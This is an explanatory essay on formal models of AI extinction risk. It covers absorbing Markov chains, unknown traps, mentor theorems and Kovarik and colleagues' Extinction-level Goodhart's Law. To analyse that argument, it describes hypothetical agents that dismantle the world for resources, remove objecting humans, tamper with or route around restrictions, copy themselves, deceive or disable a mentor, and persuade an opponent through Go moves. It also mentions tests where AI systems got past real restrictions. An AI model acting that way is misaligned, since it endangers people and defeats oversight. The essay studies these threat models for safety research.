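Suppose the workshop machine has three states: running, retired and burned down. Each hour, a running machine burns down with probability 0.001, and the owner retires it with probability 0.009. Otherwise it keeps running. The retired and burned-down states are absorbing.

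Let h be the probability that a running machine eventually burns down. Either it burns in the next hour, or it is still running an hour later and faces the same probability again. So

h = 0.001 + 0.99h,

which gives h = 0.1.

Each further state that the machine can leave adds one equation. Suppose that only an overheated machine can catch fire. Each hour, a cool machine overheats with probability 0.02, and the owner retires it with probability 0.01. An overheated machine burns down with probability 0.1 and cools with probability 0.3. If c and o are the probabilities of an eventual fire from the cool and overheated states, then

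c = 0.97c + 0.02o

o = 0.1 + 0.3c + 0.6o.

The first equation gives c = 2o/3. Substituting this into the second gives o = 1/2, so c = 1/3.

A chain with n non-absorbing states has n equations of this kind, which standard elimination solves in about n³/3 multiplications. For 1,000 states, this takes a laptop less than a second. A modeller who wants the policy with the lowest risk of fire can solve a linear programme instead, which is also routine at this size. Absorbing states complicate the theory of long-run average reward, because the best average then depends on where the agent starts, but the problem remains solvable.

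Such models take a lot of computation to solve because they are large. A model with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, far too many to list, whether or not any of them is absorbing.

### Unknown traps cost information

Suppose a control panel has 1,024 identical levers, and exactly one would burn down the machine. An agent can't identify that lever by computation alone. If it tries the levers one at a time, it will pull about half of them, on average, before it starts the fire. An engineer with the wiring diagram could identify the lever for the agent by answering ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. But if each lever independently had a 50% chance of being fatal, the agent would need 1,024 answers to identify the fatal ones.

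In a communicating environment, the agent could get this information by trial and error, but in an environment with traps it needs another source. Plaut and colleagues sort existing guarantees by how they deal with this problem. Some assume that every error is recoverable, some provide a mentor, and others give the agent prior knowledge. In some models with prior knowledge, the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic. In others, it knows one fully safe policy and is periodically reset. Both kinds require someone to have identified the catastrophic actions, or a safe way to act, before the agent starts.

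Earlier results for agents that can ask for outside help, including Kosoy's, assume finitely many states, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. Given enough time, such an agent can ask about every state. With 10³⁰ states it never will, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to others, as in Plaut and colleagues' mentor theorem.

A designer can also lack information about values. In their November paper, Marklund and colleagues distinguish empirical uncertainty, when a designer does not know the facts, from specification uncertainty, when a designer could in principle write something down but hasn't done the work. They treat uncertainty about the true reward as entirely specification uncertainty. An unknown trap involves empirical uncertainty, and a designer cannot discover it by thinking harder about what people want.

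### Deciding which states stand for catastrophe

The equations for the overheating machine still give one third and one half if a modeller renames the "burned down" state "humanity extinct", though people draw a different conclusion from them.

This matters particularly for Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. Kovarik and colleagues call this the weak version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, so it could be true even if no AI system ever became powerful enough to cause extinction. A quantitative version would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause extinction.

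Suppose a modeller tests the law on a grid of 25 squares, one of which has a red button that stands for extinction. A goal is a ranking of the squares where the agent could end up. Each square comes first in one out of every 25 rankings, so 4% of goals lead a perfect optimiser to the button, and the law is false in this model. If the modeller instead declares that 24 of the squares stand for extinction, the figure rises to 96% and the law looks true. The grid and the agent are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many squares the modeller chose to label as extinction.

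Kovarik's alternative is an interpretation mapping, a function φ that assigns each model state a real-world state. A model state counts as extinction only if everyone on Earth is dead in the corresponding real-world state. A goal encourages extinction if every outcome it ranks above some level is an extinction state. The law holds in a model if the set of such goals is large, though "large" still needs to be defined.

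Nobody can write φ out in full, because nobody can list every state of the world. An informal description is still useful because it commits the modeller to one interpretation of the model. For example, if the rules of chess describe a game between two friends, no position corresponds to anyone's death. If they represent a medieval war, some positions correspond to many deaths, but chess is not an accurate model of war. A modeller who has described φ can't use the first interpretation to defend the model's accuracy and the second to draw alarming conclusions.

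The mapping also shows when a model's states leave out too much. A superintelligent AI that can act only by placing stones on a Go board might spell out messages over many moves and persuade its opponent to help it. No single board position would record this, so each state would have to be a whole history of play, making the model far larger.

But an absurd interpretation φ can make the law true in every model, for example by mapping every state to the Earth exploding. Kovarik therefore requires the interpretation to be at least somewhat accurate, but admits to having no formal definition of what counts as accurate. Someone still has to judge whether an interpretation is accurate enough, though other people can now see that judgement and dispute it.

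Marklund and colleagues' November definition avoids labels by calculating the catastrophic threshold from the reward function, the simplest distribution and how the world would change without the agent. The modeller still has to supply the last of these, so a poor forecast of the world without the agent would misplace the threshold.

### What a model has to contain

In Kovarik and colleagues' rocket example, Bob argues that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will move before the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob can test this argument without an accurate simulation of the flight, but their model must represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and include the time the flight takes. Even a model with all these features may not settle the dispute. For example, if it omits the Moon's diameter, it can't distinguish a near miss from a landing.

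They then apply the same method to an argument for the law, which they present as representative but do not endorse.

1. People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. Without further constraints, an imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.
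3. In the extreme, such disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also object to it, which may give the agent a reason to remove them first.
4. Restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the world offers many ways round them.

Each step implies a condition on the model. For the first, the things people care about can't be basic elements of the model, so an environment with two actions called "help" and "harm" fails. For the second, the agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually anything, which rules out most video games because their scenery can't be changed. For the third, some outcomes must represent extinction, so a perfect simulation of a distant, uninhabited part of the universe would fail.

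A model can meet the condition for the fourth step by containing other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly, by letting the agent copy itself, by placing every restriction inside the environment, where the agent can tamper with it, or by including dynamics that the designer did not know about.

Whatever the argument, the modeller must also have made a real attempt to represent the phenomenon, and can't, for instance, invent a speed for the Moon.

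Solvability is a separate condition. It requires that experts can find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this condition. A model that doesn't meet it may still be useful for experiments.

None of these conditions requires permanence. A model could satisfy the wording of the third with an outcome called extinction that the agent can leave on the next step, although real extinction is permanent. Requiring that state to be absorbing rules this out. But having an absorbing state does not ensure that a model meets the conditions, since the overheating machine has one and fails most of them.

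The list also depends on the chosen threshold. In an online discussion of the paper by Kovarik and colleagues, one reader objected that literal extinction is an odd outcome to study, because it may depend on things like whether aliens would pay an AI to preserve human minds. The reader suggested a better than even chance that AI kills more than a billion people. Kovarik replied that the method does not depend on the choice of outcome, but that an accident could kill a billion people and still leave humanity in control of its future. Another reader argued that, if "extinction" is meant literally, a model must also represent the agent's incentives to bargain with other powerful agents.

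### Four models against the conditions

The table applies the conditions to four models. Several of the verdicts are debatable, because the conditions are informal.

| Condition | Omitted features | Specification complexity | Learning with a mentor | Grid with a fatal button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valued things are not basic elements | No | Partly | No | No |
| Agent can dismantle almost anything | Partly | No | Not modelled | No |
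| Some outcomes represent extinction | Only if a floor does | Only if low-value outcomes do | Only if a trap does | Yes, by label |
| Agent can get round restrictions | No | Partly, through unforeseen dynamics | Partly, through unforeseen dynamics | No |
| Real attempt at accuracy | Partly | Partly | Yes, for supervised systems | No |
| Experts can solve it | Yes | Bounds only | Bounds only | Yes |

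Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted features is most useful for the second step of the argument, because the agent frees resources by sacrificing whatever its proxy leaves out. It can't test the first step, since the features are basic elements of the model. Kovarik points out that anyone living inside the model who had its description could choose a safe goal by telling the agent to maximise whichever feature is lowest. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, this gives about 3.32 of each, which happens to be the best feasible result. The real difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the features.

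The specification-complexity theorem of Marklund and colleagues addresses the first step instead. The designer has to fix the proxy before learning which outcomes are attainable, so the environment can contain dynamics that the designer did not foresee. But the outcomes have no internal parts for an agent to dismantle, and the model has no restrictions for it to get round. The theorem can show how much information a safe objective would need if people's values had very little pattern. It does not address why an agent would disrupt the world or whether anyone could stop the agent.

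The mentor theorem supports the more hopeful conclusion that an agent can learn to perform well among unknown traps while needing less and less help. But it assumes that the mentor is outside the environment and that the agent can't deceive, hurry or disable them, so it doesn't show that asking for help would work if the agent had a reason to interfere with the mentor.

In the grid with a fatal button, anyone can work out the best policy for any reward. An optimal agent presses the button if its reward favours doing so, and a large enough penalty prevents it. Kovarik sees a general problem here, because a modeller must specify which states are catastrophic to study catastrophe formally, and a designer can then use the same specification to penalise them.

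That objection is weaker than it looks, because the modeller may know things that the designer inside the model does not. In the specification theorem, the designer can convey only a limited number of bits about the true reward, so the designer can't use the easy penalty. But the modeller then has to justify that limit and, in this case, the assumption that rewards are independent.

### Could the risk be invisible?

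Kovarik and colleagues find that each condition on the argument seems to make a model significantly more complex, and none of the environments they use to illustrate these conditions is solvable. Experiments might replace proofs, but they may require building increasingly powerful AI, which would add to any risk. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that AI-caused extinction is a phenomenon "invisible to existing scientific methods". Kovarik also conjectures that the law fails in every model simple enough to analyse easily, though it may hold in the real world.

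If that is right, the lack of a proof is poor evidence of safety. Suppose someone gives the law a 50% chance of being true and would expect no convincing proof if it were false. If they think there is a 90% chance that a true law would have been convincingly proved by now, the lack of a proof should lower their confidence to 9%. If they put that chance at only 5%, their confidence should fall only to 49%. A missing proof does not count in favour of the law either, and someone who accepts it on other grounds still has to defend those grounds.

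The case for invisibility is tentative, because Kovarik and colleagues do not prove that every model meeting their conditions is intractable. Their test of solvability is also stricter than many arguments need, since a proof can establish what an optimal strategy achieves without finding the strategy. For example, John Nash proved that the first player can always force a win in the board game Hex, but his short proof does not identify the winning moves. Similarly, the bounds in the specification theorem hold without anyone working out what the agent would do.

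Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into independent parts and studying each with a manageable model. Researchers have in effect begun to do this, with theorems about specifying values, theorems about why agents gain power, and security tests in which AI systems have got past real restrictions. But the results are hard to combine. The power-seeking theorems assume an optimal agent in a fully observable finite MDP, whereas the specification theorem has no time steps. Anyone who uses both in one argument has to show that their assumptions can hold in the same world, and a model of that world may be as complicated as the one the division was meant to avoid.

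The theorems of 2026 reach catastrophic conclusions in models simple enough to analyse, so they look like counterexamples to Kovarik's conjecture. But Cross and colleagues prove only that disastrous proxies exist, whereas the law is about virtually all goals. The specification theorem is closer to a counterexample, since it covers every proxy that carries too little information. However, it resembles an example that Kovarik calls silly, in which the outcomes are infinite strings of digits, one string chosen at random is utopia and all the others are extinction. The law holds in that example because specifying the good string takes infinite information. Marklund and colleagues' model is much less contrived, and they argue for its assumptions with the example of a coding agent. It refutes the conjecture only if real values are nearly as patternless as the theorem requires, which the proof cannot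 show.

AI may soon make solvability much less of an obstacle. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes frontier AI systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. Within a few months, AI alone or people with heavy AI assistance have solved dozens of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. A team of experts with these systems could probably analyse models that looked intractable in 2024, including some that meet more of the conditions.

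If an agent can't observe the full state of its environment and has no time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given state with more than a given probability. This includes whether an agent could bring about an absorbing catastrophe, though AI might still answer many particular cases.

Better theorem-proving helps much less to show that a model fits the world. Mathematicians check many of the new proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, show why this check matters. According to Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*,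 OpenAI proved in September 2026 that the equations can break down, but only with a specially designed external force, which left the central version of the question open. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof without such a force, but Hindustan Times reported that a numerical certificate it depends on had yet to be released.

Mathematicians already agreed on which version was central, so they could see that OpenAI had not settled it. Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, however, has no agreed formal statement to check a theorem against. Kovarik and colleagues deliberately define it loosely, so anyone who proves a version of it will also have to argue that their "virtually any goal" includes the goals developers might give an AI system.
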